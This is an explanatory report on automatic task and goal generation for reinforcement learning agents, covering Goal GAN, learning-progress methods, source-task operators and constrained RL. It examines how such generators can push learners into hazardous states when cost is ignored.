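# Automatic task and goal generation for reinforcement learning agents, and how to keep the generated tasks safe

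## Tasks, goals and unsafe states in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. It needs tasks to practise on, and their order matters because an agent that starts with easy tasks can often go on to learn harder ones that it could not have learned from scratch. In *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) trace this idea in machine learning back to the early 1990s, and they found that people still designed most such practice sequences by hand. Automatic task generation instead uses a second program, the generator, to invent tasks for the agent (the learner, from here on) and change their difficulty as it improves. Some errors made during training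 can be dangerous, though, and a generator that tracks only the learner's scores can steer the learner towards them.

### A robot in a maze

In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) built a simulated maze that is small enough to use for explaining all the basic terms. We can picture the learner as a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a square floor. Walls block part of the floor, and another part is hazardous, meaning the robot can drive into it but shouldn't. There is also a goal somewhere on the floor.

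The *state* is the robot's position, given by two coordinates. An *action* is a small displacement from that position. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. Here it is −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal, so a shorter route loses less. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the robot can try different actions in the same state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting corner until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many episodes.

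A *task* consists of the states and actions, how actions change the state, the starting position, the reward and the conditions that end an episode, so changing the goal creates a different task.

If the goal is now at the far end of the top row and the robot starts with a random policy, as learners usually do, it will almost never reach the goal. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, every failure scores −200, whether the robot spent the time spinning in its corner or got within a metre of the goal. The robot learns by shifting its policy towards actions that came before higher returns, so it can't learn from these failures, which all have the same return. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else has the same problem. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*, and Narvekar and colleagues list them among the reasons why learning a hard task directly can be very slow.

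One fix is to reward the robot for getting closer to the goal, which makes the reward *dense*. This works if the designer knows what counts as progress. In a maze, rewarding the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal may lead it into a wall or across the hazard.

Starting with easier tasks avoids the need for this knowledge. If the goal is two steps from the start, even a robot that moves at random sometimes reaches it. Those episodes score higher than the others, so the policy changes, and soon the robot reaches the goal every time. The goal can then be moved further away. A robot that can already cover half the distance has to find only the other half by chance. This approach requires goals at the edge of what the learner can do. Goal GAN, the generator in this report's first case, selects goals that the learner reaches sometimes but not always.

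### Contexts and curricula

A *context* is a list of numbers that specifies one task from a family. In the maze, it consists of the goal's horizontal and vertical positions (each from −9 to 9) and its tolerance (from 0.25 to 5), which is how near the robot must come to succeed. With a tolerance of 5, the robot needs little precision and can succeed even when the goal is inside a wall, by coming close enough from outside.

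Practice on one goal can help with another only if the policy receives the current goal. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input along with the state, so a single network can serve every goal on the floor and reuse what it has learned about the corridors. The policy that Koprulu and colleagues train takes the whole context as input, including the tolerance.

The *target task* is the one the learner must eventually do. In the maze, it is a spread of goals along the top row. A *source task* is a simpler task that the learner practises first because the skill should carry over. A *curriculum* is the sequence of tasks, or of probability distributions over tasks, that leads from source tasks to the target task. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate a curriculum with Quick Chess, a game for teaching children chess. It begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king,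 which the player must keep alive, and continues by stages to full chess.

Their survey divides curriculum learning into three parts. *Task generation* creates the candidate tasks, such as small boards or nearby goals. *Sequencing* puts them in order and decides when to move on. *Transfer* carries what the learner gained from one task into the next. In the maze, transfer takes almost no work because the same network keeps training. It takes more work in chess, where a new stage brings new pieces and moves. Practice on a badly chosen source task can also leave the learner worse at the target task, which is known as negative transfer. As of 2020, most of the research was on sequencing, and the survey found very little formal work on generation.

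Researchers who compare a curriculum with direct training can count the time spent on source tasks, or leave it out and look only at the target task. Either approach is defensible if training on the source tasks takes few resources. Researchers must also choose whether to count harm that occurs during the source tasks.

### The constrained problem

The agent incurs a *cost* of 0.25 for each step inside the maze's hazardous area. This cost represents harm and is recorded separately from the reward. The states in which the agent incurs a cost are the *unsafe states*. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated robot tasks by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a robot incurs a cost by driving into a hazardous patch, touching a pillar or displacing a fragile vase.

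Constrained reinforcement learning then asks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ D

Here E stands for the expected value over episodes and over the target tasks, and D is the *safety threshold*, a limit that a person sets. (Most papers also discount later rewards and costs slightly, which changes nothing in the argument.)

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to simply subtract the cost from the reward. First, nobody can tell beforehand which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. With a small penalty, the robot cuts through the hazard and takes the penalty. With a severe one, it may learn nothing, since staying in the corner is the surest way to avoid the penalty. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the learner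 within the cost limit during training.

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that adjusts itself. Ray and colleagues write the combined objective as L(θ, λ) = f(θ) − λ·g(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, f is the expected reward, g is the expected cost minus D, and the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost, never below zero. Training repeatedly makes small changes to θ to raise L and to λ to lower L. Raising λ lowers L exactly when g is positive, so λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is under it. Suppose D is 1 and the robot incurs a cost of 3 per episode. With a step size of 0.1, each update at that cost adds 0.2 to λ, and the penalty for taking the shortcut through the hazard grows until going around it gives a higher L.

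Lagrangian methods react late because the multiplier accumulates past violations. Cost has to run too high for a while before the penalty takes effect, and the penalty then stays high after the cost has dropped. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the resulting swings, during which the agent breaks its constraint, and add terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. They reported a new best result on OpenAI's benchmark. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method, even after much tuning, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised problem. Training with a Lagrangian method therefore pushes the learner to stay under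 the limit but doesn't guarantee that it did.

A cost function also covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints therefore just move the problem of specifying what we want from one function to another. They reply, in part, that a reward for assembling widgets is of little use for another job, while a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. So when a generator changes the task, the reward changes too, but the cost function can stay the same.

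### An average is not a ban

A limit on expected cost allows some odd behaviour. When D = 1 in the maze, a robot can meet the limit by spending four steps in the hazard in every episode, or by avoiding the hazard in nine episodes out of ten and spending forty steps there in the tenth.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has an even smaller example, in which an agent can either stop or keep choosing an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If the damage may never exceed 5, the best policy does exactly 5 units in every episode. If only the average must stay at 5, an optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 at each turn. It follows that about one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in six with 10 or more. Simulated robots show the same spread between episodes. On a driving task in *Saute RL*, a Lagrangian method had an average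 safety cost of 16.65 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had safety costs of 51 or more. The paper's own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, averaged 0.22 with nearly the same task score.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One caps the probability of entering an unsafe state. Another requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1, which amounts to a ban when the limit is zero. The survey's "state constraint" caps the average (expected) number of visits to unsafe states, though its name might suggest a ban.

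A limit on the average number of unsafe steps also limits the chance of entering an unsafe state. If a robot averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, then at most 5 per cent of its episodes can contain any, because each such episode contributes at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a carefully chosen cost to get a guarantee of this sort, and notes that the reverse does not hold. For example, a robot that enters the hazard in 4 per cent of its episodes and stays for ten steps each time meets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of entry, but averages 0.4 unsafe steps per episode.

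At D = 0, the maze's threshold, the difference disappears in theory. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. But a threshold of zero is hard for a Lagrangian method to meet, because the average cost can't fall below it and the basic update can therefore only raise λ or leave it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) ran such methods with a threshold of 0 instead of the 25 used in earlier work on the same benchmark, and they became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward.

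### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The constrained problem constrains only the final policy's behavior on the target tasks. It does not cover the thousands of training episodes before that, or the practice tasks that a generator chose for them. The robot could enter the hazard throughout training and still count as a complete success if its final policy avoids it.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. Koprulu and colleagues use constraint violation regret, which adds up only the expected cost above D. The final cost and the training cost can differ a lot. Across 18 simulated robot tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, finished with under 3 per cent of plain PPO's excess cost. Its average cost per step over the whole of training was still about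 a quarter of plain PPO's final rate, though some of that cost was within the limit. It also earned only 24 per cent of plain PPO's reward. A low training cost means little by itself, since a robot that never leaves its corner incurs no cost.

One direct way to reduce violations during training is a safety filter, which checks each action and overrides the dangerous ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can sharply reduce these violations, or eliminate them, without hurting performance. A task generator offers another way, because it determines where the learner practises.

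How much harm an agent can do during training depends on where it trains. In a simulator with no outside connections, a collision damages nothing real and the next episode starts with the robot intact, so only the final policy can hurt anyone. Training can still affect that policy, because an agent that picks up bad habits on badly chosen tasks may keep them. A physical robot can break things, including itself, from the first episode. A program that trains on live computer systems can also do lasting harm, such as deleting a file or sending a message that can't be recalled. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, mentions robotics and internet-based tasks as places where algorithms will have to be safe while they are still learning. Ray and colleagues expected training to move out of simulators over time, mainly because human behaviour is so hard to simulate. Most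 experiments on safe training still take place in simulation, so the violations they count are only a proxy for real damage.

A generator for the maze chooses three numbers for each task, two for the goal's position and one for its tolerance. It might base this choice on how often the robot succeeds, how quickly its success rate is climbing, or how much better a second agent does on the same task. None of these criteria includes the 0.25 for a step in the hazard. The question for each of the cases is therefore which criteria the generator uses to pick a task, and whether harm is one of them.

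## Goal GAN: generating goals the agent can sometimes reach

Training a robot to reach any spot on a floor requires deciding which spots it should practise on first. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018, preprint 2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues introduced Goal GAN, which makes this choice using a neural network trained on the agent's recent successes and failures. Earlier programs also chose goals automatically, by dividing the space of goals into regions and keeping statistics on each one.

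### Coverage and intermediate difficulty

In Goal GAN, a goal g stands for all the states within a small distance ε of g. The learner gets a reward of 1 when it enters this set, which ends the episode, and 0 until then. An episode's return is therefore either 1 or 0, and the expected return for a goal is just the probability of success:

R_g(π) = P(policy π reaches g within T steps)

The quantity to maximise is *coverage*, the average of this probability over all the goals that the learner should eventually be able to reach:

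coverage(π) = E[R_g(π)], where g is a random test goal

A policy that always reaches one half of the floor and never reaches the other half has a coverage of 0.5.

The obvious way to raise coverage is to practise on random goals from the whole space. But most of those are still out of a new learner's reach, and some may lie where no policy could ever get to. Florensa and colleagues train instead on *goals of intermediate difficulty*:

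{g : R_min ≤ R_g(π) ≤ R_max}, with R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.9

The lower bound excludes goals that give the learner almost no successes to learn from. Without the upper bound, the generator could keep proposing a few goals that the learner has already mastered.

The exact values of R_min and R_max hardly matter. For most goals, the success rate is measured from at most four attempts, so it can't fall strictly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Any R_min in the first gap and any R_max in the second select the same goals. In practice, a goal qualifies if the learner both succeeded and failed at it in the latest round. This test is noisy. A goal with a true success rate of 0.5 has a one in eight chance of producing all successes or all failures in four attempts, and a goal attempted only once can never qualify.

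Florensa and colleagues also assume that practice in one area lets the agent reach nearby goals at least occasionally, and that every reachable goal has a policy that reaches it reliably.

### The training loop

The generator needs some reachable goals to start from. Florensa and colleagues run the untrained policy, record the places it happens to visit, and train the generator to propose those places. After that, the method repeats the same steps each round.

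The program first labels each goal from the last round of practice. It computes the fraction of attempts that succeeded and sets the label y to 1 if that fraction lies between the two bounds, and to 0 otherwise. These attempts come from slightly older versions of the policy. When Florensa and colleagues ran three fresh attempts per goal to get more accurate labels, the learner did only slightly better.

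The labels then train two networks, which together form a variant of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The *goal generator* G turns a few random numbers z into a goal. The *goal discriminator* D gives each goal a score, and its training minimises the average of

y·(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)·(D(g) + 1)² + (D(G(z)) + 1)²

So D learns to output 1 for goals of intermediate difficulty, and −1 both for other goals and for whatever G produces. G is trained to minimise D(G(z))², so it does best where D outputs 0. If we ignore the middle term, D outputs 0 where good goals and generated goals are equally common, because its targets of 1 and −1 average to 0 there. This pushes G to match the distribution of good goals.

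Florensa and colleagues added the middle term to an existing type of GAN. A standard GAN learns only from examples of what it should produce, and here those are scarce because few goals have intermediate difficulty at any one time. The middle term lets the GAN also learn from failed goals, which are plentiful. Each failed goal pushes D's output towards −1 for nearby goals, so G's loss rises if it generates goals there. Goals that have become too easy have the same effect.

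Next, G generates 200 new goals, and the program adds random noise to each coordinate, which moves some of them beyond the area the learner already knows. Another 100 come from a store of earlier goals, because a network that trains only on new goals tends to lose its old skills. A goal enters the store only if it is more than ε away from every goal already there, which keeps the store from filling with near-copies.

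Finally, the learner practises on this mixture for five policy updates of 100 episodes each, and the results determine the next labels. That is 500 episodes for 300 goals, or fewer than two attempts per goal on average.

### One round with five goals

Suppose a robot starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor and makes four attempts at each of five goals. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity both rounds use the same goals.

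| Goal | Location | Round 1 successes | Label | Round 2 successes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beside the start | 4 of 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| B | at the first corner | 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| C | past the first corner | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| D | at the far end | 0 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| E | inside a wall | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

After round 1, the discriminator learns to score B and C high and the rest low, so the generator concentrates its new goals around the first corner. The noise places some of them further along. The robot practises on these and on a few old goals near A, and by the next round it has mastered B and reached D once. The generator now concentrates its goals between C and D. Coverage of the four reachable goals has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

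In round 1, the data doesn't distinguish D, which is too far away for now, from E, which is impossible. The difference shows up only because the robot improves and eventually reaches D.

### What the experiments found

The main learner was a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, which researchers call an ant. To reach a goal, it had to bring its centre of mass within half a metre of a given position. Florensa and colleagues tested it in an open square ten metres across and in a U-shaped maze. They compared Goal GAN with four alternatives over ten runs each, and Goal GAN learned fastest in both settings.

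Training on uniformly random goals worked very badly. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal didn't help, because the ant ended up not moving. Two adaptive methods did better, but not as well as Goal GAN: asymmetric self-play, in which a second agent sets the goals, and SAGG-RIAC, which looks for goals where performance is changing.

In Goal GAN's maze runs, only about 20 per cent of the practice goals had intermediate difficulty, although that share held steady as the ant improved. To test whether the labels mattered, Florensa and colleagues trained the GAN on every goal from the previous round. Noise still spread the goals outwards, but regardless of what the ant could do, and the ant learned more slowly. They also tested an ideal version that drew random feasible goals and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. Goal GAN's learning came close to that of the ideal version, which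 needed orders of magnitude more attempts to label goals.

In a maze with several branching paths and a simple moving point as the learner, coverage rose from 0.014 in the first round to 0.53 in the tenth, 0.78 in the thirtieth and 0.98 in the hundredth. Good goals lay in a separate place on each branch at the same time, and the generator tracked them without anyone specifying the number of branches.

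The last experiment made the space of goals much bigger than the part the point could reach. The reachable strip was 20 per cent of the space in two dimensions and well under a thousandth in six. Random goals became nearly useless as dimensions were added, while Goal GAN's performance declined much less. Training with a plain distance reward gave a perfect result, since the best route was a straight line.

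### Starting next to the goal

Goal GAN keeps the starting state fixed and varies the goal. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) does the opposite, for tasks such as putting a ring on a peg or turning a key in a lock. The robot starts with the key almost in its final position, then starts from states further away as it learns.

The program makes the robot perform 50 random actions from the current good starting states and uses the states along the way as new starts. It keeps those from which the learner succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. It uses random actions because any state the arm has moved into must be physically possible, whereas a small random change to the joint angles could put the arm inside the peg.

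When starts were sampled uniformly from the whole range, a standard algorithm succeeded about 10 per cent of the time on the ring task and 2 per cent on the key task, mostly when the ring or key was already nearly in place. With the reverse curriculum, the robot learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. A version that dropped the difficulty bounds and expanded from every recent start was slower, but still did better than uniform sampling.

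The method requires that someone can place the robot in any state, that at least one successful state is known, and that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. The last condition rules out tasks with major irreversible steps. Much serious harm is irreversible, and the method has no way of dealing with tasks that risk irreversible harm. Florensa and colleagues noticed that their trained robots used contact with objects instead of avoiding it. They saw this as a strength, and it may well be one for fitting a ring. But a robot that has learned to lean on objects would need a separate penalty for leaning on fragile ones.

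Later researchers mostly criticised the random actions. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) argues that random movements will probably miss difficult states, and its method works backwards along human demonstrations instead. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warned that the generated starts may be biased, which could make the policy overfit to them or slow the expansion. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) also works backwards along demonstrations, but adds a second stage that widens the range of starts. Because a person chose the demonstrated route, following it might keep practice away from some hazards, though these methods use demonstrations for efficiency.

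### Learning progress

A success rate measures how well the learner performs now. *Learning progress* measures how fast its performance is changing. (Regret, which compares the learner with a stronger agent, is another option.)

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, used learning progress in SAGG-RIAC. In their robot-arm experiment, each attempt gets a competence score from −1 to 0. It is 0 if the hand arrives at the goal, −0.5 if it covers half the distance and −1 if it gets no closer. The program divides the goal space into regions and computes an interest value for each from its last ζ attempts:

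interest = |sum of older half's scores − sum of newer half's scores| / ζ

If the five older scores in a region are all −0.8 and the five newer ones are all −0.4, the interest is |−4 + 2| / 10 = 0.2. If all ten are −0.8, or all ten are 0, the interest is zero. The measure therefore filters out both hopeless and mastered regions without setting bounds on the success rate. Because it uses the absolute value, a decline also raises interest, so a robot that is losing a skill goes back to practise it. Typically, 70 per cent of goals come from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, 20 per cent from anywhere, and 10 per cent from close to the worst attempt in an interesting region.

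The arm had 15 joints and could reach less than a ninth of the goal space, and the program gradually found the limits of its reach. For part of that time, it set almost all its goals out of reach. This happened because large regions with a small reachable edge started with good scores, and when failures lowered the average, the method counted the decline as interesting.

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, adapted the idea to whole environments. In their method, ALP-GMM, each task is a list of numbers, such as the height and spacing of the stumps on a track that a simulated walker must cross. After each episode, the program finds the most similar earlier task and computes the absolute learning progress:

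ALP = |r_new − r_old|

where r_new and r_old are the total rewards on the two tasks. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters to the 250 most recent tasks and their ALP values, and draws most new tasks from clusters with a high average ALP. A fifth of the tasks are random.

After 20 million steps, a two-legged walker had mastered 39.6 per cent of the test tracks with ALP-GMM and 18.2 per cent with random tasks. With a wider range of stump heights, which made more tracks impossible, it mastered 34.3 per cent with ALP-GMM and 12.6 per cent with random tasks. On a harder set of tracks, ALP-GMM reached 80 per cent and a curriculum designed by experts reached 68 per cent. Random tasks soon brought a large four-legged walker to nearly 100 per cent on the stump tracks, so it didn't need a curriculum.

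Portelas and colleagues object that intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee any progress. If a door on the way to a goal jams at random half the time, the success rate stays at 0.5 however well the robot drives, so Goal GAN would keep selecting that goal. Florensa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every reachable goal can be reached reliably, but that may be false with real doors. Over a long window, the interest value SAGG-RIAC assigns to the goal would shrink towards zero. ALP-GMM is also meant to track learning progress, but its formula compares single episodes, so random variation can count as progress. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, two attempts at the jamming door differ half the time, so the average ALP is 0.5 although the robot has learned nothing.

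In the ant experiments, Florensa and colleagues tried learning progress as the criterion for choosing goals in their method. Learning was very similar, but the agent needed extra attempts to measure performance before and after each update.

### Seven generators on the same tracks

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) compared seven generators on variants of the stump tracks and tested each with different amounts of expert knowledge. The table gives the percentage of test tracks the walker had mastered at the end of training. "Easy start" means the generator was also given a region of easy tasks to begin from.

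| Difficulty in the test | Random tasks | Goal GAN | Goal GAN, easy start | ALP-GMM | ALP-GMM, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 80% of tracks impossible | 18.0 | 12.7 | 39.7 | 43.5 | 48.4 |
| Half of tracks trivial | 18.0 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Learner erased twice during training | 27.8 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Easy and hard tracks scattered | 30.3 | 34.7 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 42.5 |
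| Different bodies and algorithms | 22.3 | 16.2 | 27.5 | 31.3 | 29.8 |

The first row matters most for the claim that Goal GAN finds the feasible part of a large space. Goal GAN more than doubled the result of random tasks when it had an easy start, but did no better than random without one, presumably because a generator trained only on failures has no positive examples to learn from. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Goal GAN, because its original version takes starting goals from the places the untrained policy reaches, which isn't possible when each task is a whole track.

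Goal GAN also did badly when the experimenters erased the learner's memory partway through. Its store of old goals and its networks change slowly, so for a while it kept setting tasks that suited the skill the walker had lost. ALP-GMM responds to both falling and rising performance, and it continued to work well.

Portelas and Oudeyer worked on both ALP-GMM and the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution, although the team tried about 70 settings for each method. They also found that on a more varied obstacle course, no method got a climbing robot to master more than 1 per cent of its test tasks, even though such robots could learn good climbing policies on a narrower range of tasks.

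### Reachability and harm

The benchmark counts mastered tracks but doesn't count crashes separately. On the stump tracks, the episode ends with a penalty of 100 if the walker's head hits something, and this counts toward the same total as the reward for moving forward. If the walker crosses one track and crashes on a similar one, the two rewards are far apart, so ALP is high and ALP-GMM can perversely generate more tracks of that kind.

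Goal GAN has no such penalty. In the corridor example, suppose a hazardous patch covers the floor just before goal D. The robot's attempts and successes are the same as before, so D still gets a label of 1 in round 2, and the generator keeps sending the robot across the patch. At the cost of 0.25 per step that Koprulu and colleagues use in their maze, an eight-step crossing would give each successful attempt a total cost of 2. Even after the robot has mastered D, the store of old goals can bring D back.

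A hazard that ends the episode, such as a staircase the robot can fall down, would affect the labels, because a fall counts as a failure. If the robot always fell, the method would learn not to propose that goal, as it does with the wall at E. But a robot that falls half the time has a success rate of 0.5, in the middle of the range Goal GAN targets.

Goal GAN learns to avoid goals that the learner can't reach, but nothing in it represents harm. The reward depends only on whether the learner reaches a goal, and the labels depend only on how often it does. Coverage also counts a goal inside a hazard like any other reachable goal, so even a perfect generator would train the robot to go there.

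SAGG-RIAC came closer to accounting for harm, because its general competence score can include constraints such as energy use. But Baranes and Oudeyer left constraints out of the arm experiment, and Florensa and colleagues also left them out when they used the method as a baseline. Including them might not have been enough, because the method favors regions where competence is changing. A region where the robot was gradually learning to break fewer constraints would show high progress, so the robot would practice there more.

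A simple repair to Goal GAN would be to treat any goal whose attempts incurred a cost as a negative example, with a label of 0. The discriminator would then score hazardous areas low, just as it does walls. However, the program would get those labels only after the robot had been in the hazard, and it might reject a safe goal because the robot had taken a dangerous route to it early in training. Koprulu and colleagues later tested Goal GAN and ALP-GMM in environments with hazards, against a generator that accounts for cost when it chooses tasks.

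## Source tasks: simpler tasks derived from a target task

Goal GAN changes only the goal of a task. A learner that is stuck may need other changes, such as fewer opponents, a smaller board or a better starting position. In *Source Task Creation for Curriculum Learning*, Narvekar, Sinapov and colleagues (2016) proposed operators that make such changes, turning a target task that the learner can't do yet into a simpler source task. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on their own knowledge of a domain to create source tasks.

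### The operators

The method starts from a list of settings that define a family of tasks, much like the context in the maze. For chess, these could include the size of the board, the number of each type of piece and whether castling is allowed. The values of each setting have an order, from easy to hard. The learner attempts the target task, and the program records each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. An operator is then a function

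f(target task, recorded steps) → source task

Most operators use the learner's record, so two learners stuck on the same target task can get different source tasks. *Task simplification* does not use this record and makes one setting easier, for example by removing the bishops from chess.

*Promising initialisations* helps when rewards are rare. It finds the recorded steps with the highest rewards and starts new episodes from states within a distance δ of them, so the learner must already have found some reward. The reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues, published a year later, is similar but needs a known goal state instead.

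Two operators use the learner's mistakes. A mistake is strictly any action that departs from the best policy, but the learner doesn't know that policy, so the program looks for failed episodes, actions that change nothing, and large negative rewards. *Action simplification* counts how often each action led to a mistake and removes those whose count exceeds a threshold α. *Mistake learning* rewinds the episode to ε steps before the mistake and lets the learner practise from there.

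The remaining operators set subgoals. One ends the source task at any state whose learned value (the return the learner expects from there) is above a threshold, and gives that value as the reward. Another ends the source task wherever a different source task begins. In chess, a learner could first practise giving checkmate from positions where mate is close, and then practise reaching such positions. The output of one operator can also be the input to the next.

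In 2016, a person still had to choose which of the resulting tasks to use and when.

### Ms. Pac-Man and simulated football

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the learner moves through a maze and eats pills for points, and the game ends if a ghost catches it. To test task simplification, Narvekar and colleagues trained one group of learners for 25 episodes on a hard maze, and another for 5 episodes on an easier maze and then 20 on the hard one. On average across 20 runs, the second group started the hard maze with a higher score and did substantially better over the 25 episodes.

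The test of mistake learning rewound the game by 50 steps whenever a ghost caught the learner. The learner practised from that point for five episodes and then returned to the normal game. These replays are short, so the comparison counted game steps instead of episodes. Over 20 trials of about 200,000 steps, learners with replays improved much faster than learners that always restarted from the beginning.

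Half Field Offense is a simulated football game played on half a pitch. The attackers get a reward of 1 for a goal, −0.2 if a defender takes the ball, and −0.1 if the goalkeeper takes it, the ball goes out of play, or time runs out. The attacker with the ball can pass, dribble or shoot. In the first target task, two attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper controlled by Helios, one of the best teams in the RoboCup simulation league. Goals are rare early in training.

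Narvekar and colleagues made two source tasks for this game. They used promising initialisations to create a shooting task, which starts near positions from which the learner had scored. The second, a dribbling task, ends where the shooting task begins. It also uses action simplification, with α = 100, to stop the learner from taking hopeless long shots.

Each curriculum was run 25 times, with the scoring rate measured over windows of 200 episodes. Learners that practised a sequence of source tasks finished with a significantly higher scoring rate than learners trained directly on the target. The standard error was at most 0.027, on a scale where 1 means scoring every time. A second defender was then added to make the game harder, and the original two-against-two game became a third source task. A longer sequence again did better than one that left out some of its tasks. The best curriculum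 for the easier game was part of the best one for the harder game, which suggests that a program could build curricula recursively.

### Returning to the edge of failure

Mistake learning works because it puts the learner in dangerous situations more often. In a normal game, Ms. Pac-Man might spend hundreds of steps eating pills before a ghost corners her again. After a rewind, the ghost is at most 50 steps from catching her, and the learner gets five chances in a row to find an escape.

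A simulator can restore a saved state and discard the damage, but on a machine that can break, the same operator puts the machine back where it was about to break. Suppose a robot car crashes in one of every 20 ordinary episodes. If it replays each crash five times and half the replays also end in a crash, it crashes 3.5 times per 20 ordinary episodes instead of once. The car may learn faster, but to avoid crashing more in total, it would have to finish learning in less than 29 per cent as many ordinary episodes. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment measured learning per game step and didn't report how many times a ghost caught the learner.

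If the rewind is too short, the crash may already be unavoidable, so the replay does damage and teaches nothing. If it is too long, the learner may never get back to the dangerous situation. Narvekar and colleagues used a fixed length and left choosing it as an open problem. On a physical car, someone would also have to recreate the position and speed from before the crash, which can itself be dangerous.

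The operator doesn't distinguish harm from missed opportunities. In the slides for their talk, Narvekar and colleagues list both getting eaten by a ghost and failing to eat an edible ghost as mistakes. A cautious version for real robots could replay only the mistakes that lose points, and leave the ones that damage hardware to a simulator. If the designer instead only gives harm a large negative reward, the operator selects harmful moments for extra practice.

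Simplifying a task can also go too far by removing the hazard. Practice is then safe, but the learner reaches the target task with no experience of the hazard. Some practice near failure is useful for safety, as long as the failures happen where they do no damage.

### What a source task is worth

A source task is useful only if training on it helps the learner on the target task. In their 2020 survey, Narvekar and colleagues describe four ways to measure this help. The *jumpstart* is the improvement in the learner's first scores on the target, and *asymptotic performance* is the level at which its scores settle. *Time to threshold* is how long the learner takes to reach a chosen score, and *total reward* is everything it earns by a fixed stopping point. A source task can do well on one measure and badly on another, for instance by giving the learner an early advantage that soon disappears.

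Researchers call the benefit *weak transfer* if they leave out the time spent on source tasks, and *strong transfer* if the learner comes out ahead even with that time included. Svetlik, Leonetti and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Curriculum Graph Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the stricter standard:

total experience = experience in all source tasks + experience in the target until the threshold

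In Block Dude, a puzzle game about stacking blocks to reach an exit, the learner needed about 13,500 steps to learn the best policy with a curriculum and 17,750 without one. The curriculum total is 24 per cent lower, even though it includes the steps spent on source tasks.

Making the curriculum also takes work, which most researchers don't count, partly because it is hard to measure how much effort a person put into designing one. A program that builds a curriculum by trying out many candidate tasks can use more experience than the finished curriculum saves.

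None of these measures includes harm, so a source task that saves 4,000 steps but adds 50 crashes scores the same as one that saves 4,000 steps safely. The constraint violation regret that Koprulu and colleagues use would distinguish the two if it also covered the source tasks and the candidates that were tried and rejected.

### Putting source tasks in order

Svetlik and colleagues order tasks without running them first. They estimate how useful a source task s is for a target t with a score called *transfer potential*:

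ν(s, t) = D(s, t) / (1 + |S_t| − |S_s|)

Here D(s, t) is the number of target states to which the values learned in s apply, and |S_t| and |S_s| are the numbers of states in t and s. The program drops tasks with a low score for the final target and links each remaining task to good sources. The result is a graph, so one task can draw on several others.

Svetlik and colleagues say that the formula favours small source tasks, but as written it seems to favour large ones. For a target with 1,000 states, a source with 200 states, all of which apply to the target, scores 200/801, or about 0.25, while a source with 900 such states scores 900/101, or about 8.9. The formula still makes some sense for building a chain, because it gives each task a source that is only slightly smaller, so the learner moves up in small steps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the program selected 9 of 20 candidate tasks, and its curriculum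 outperformed several that the researchers had designed by hand.

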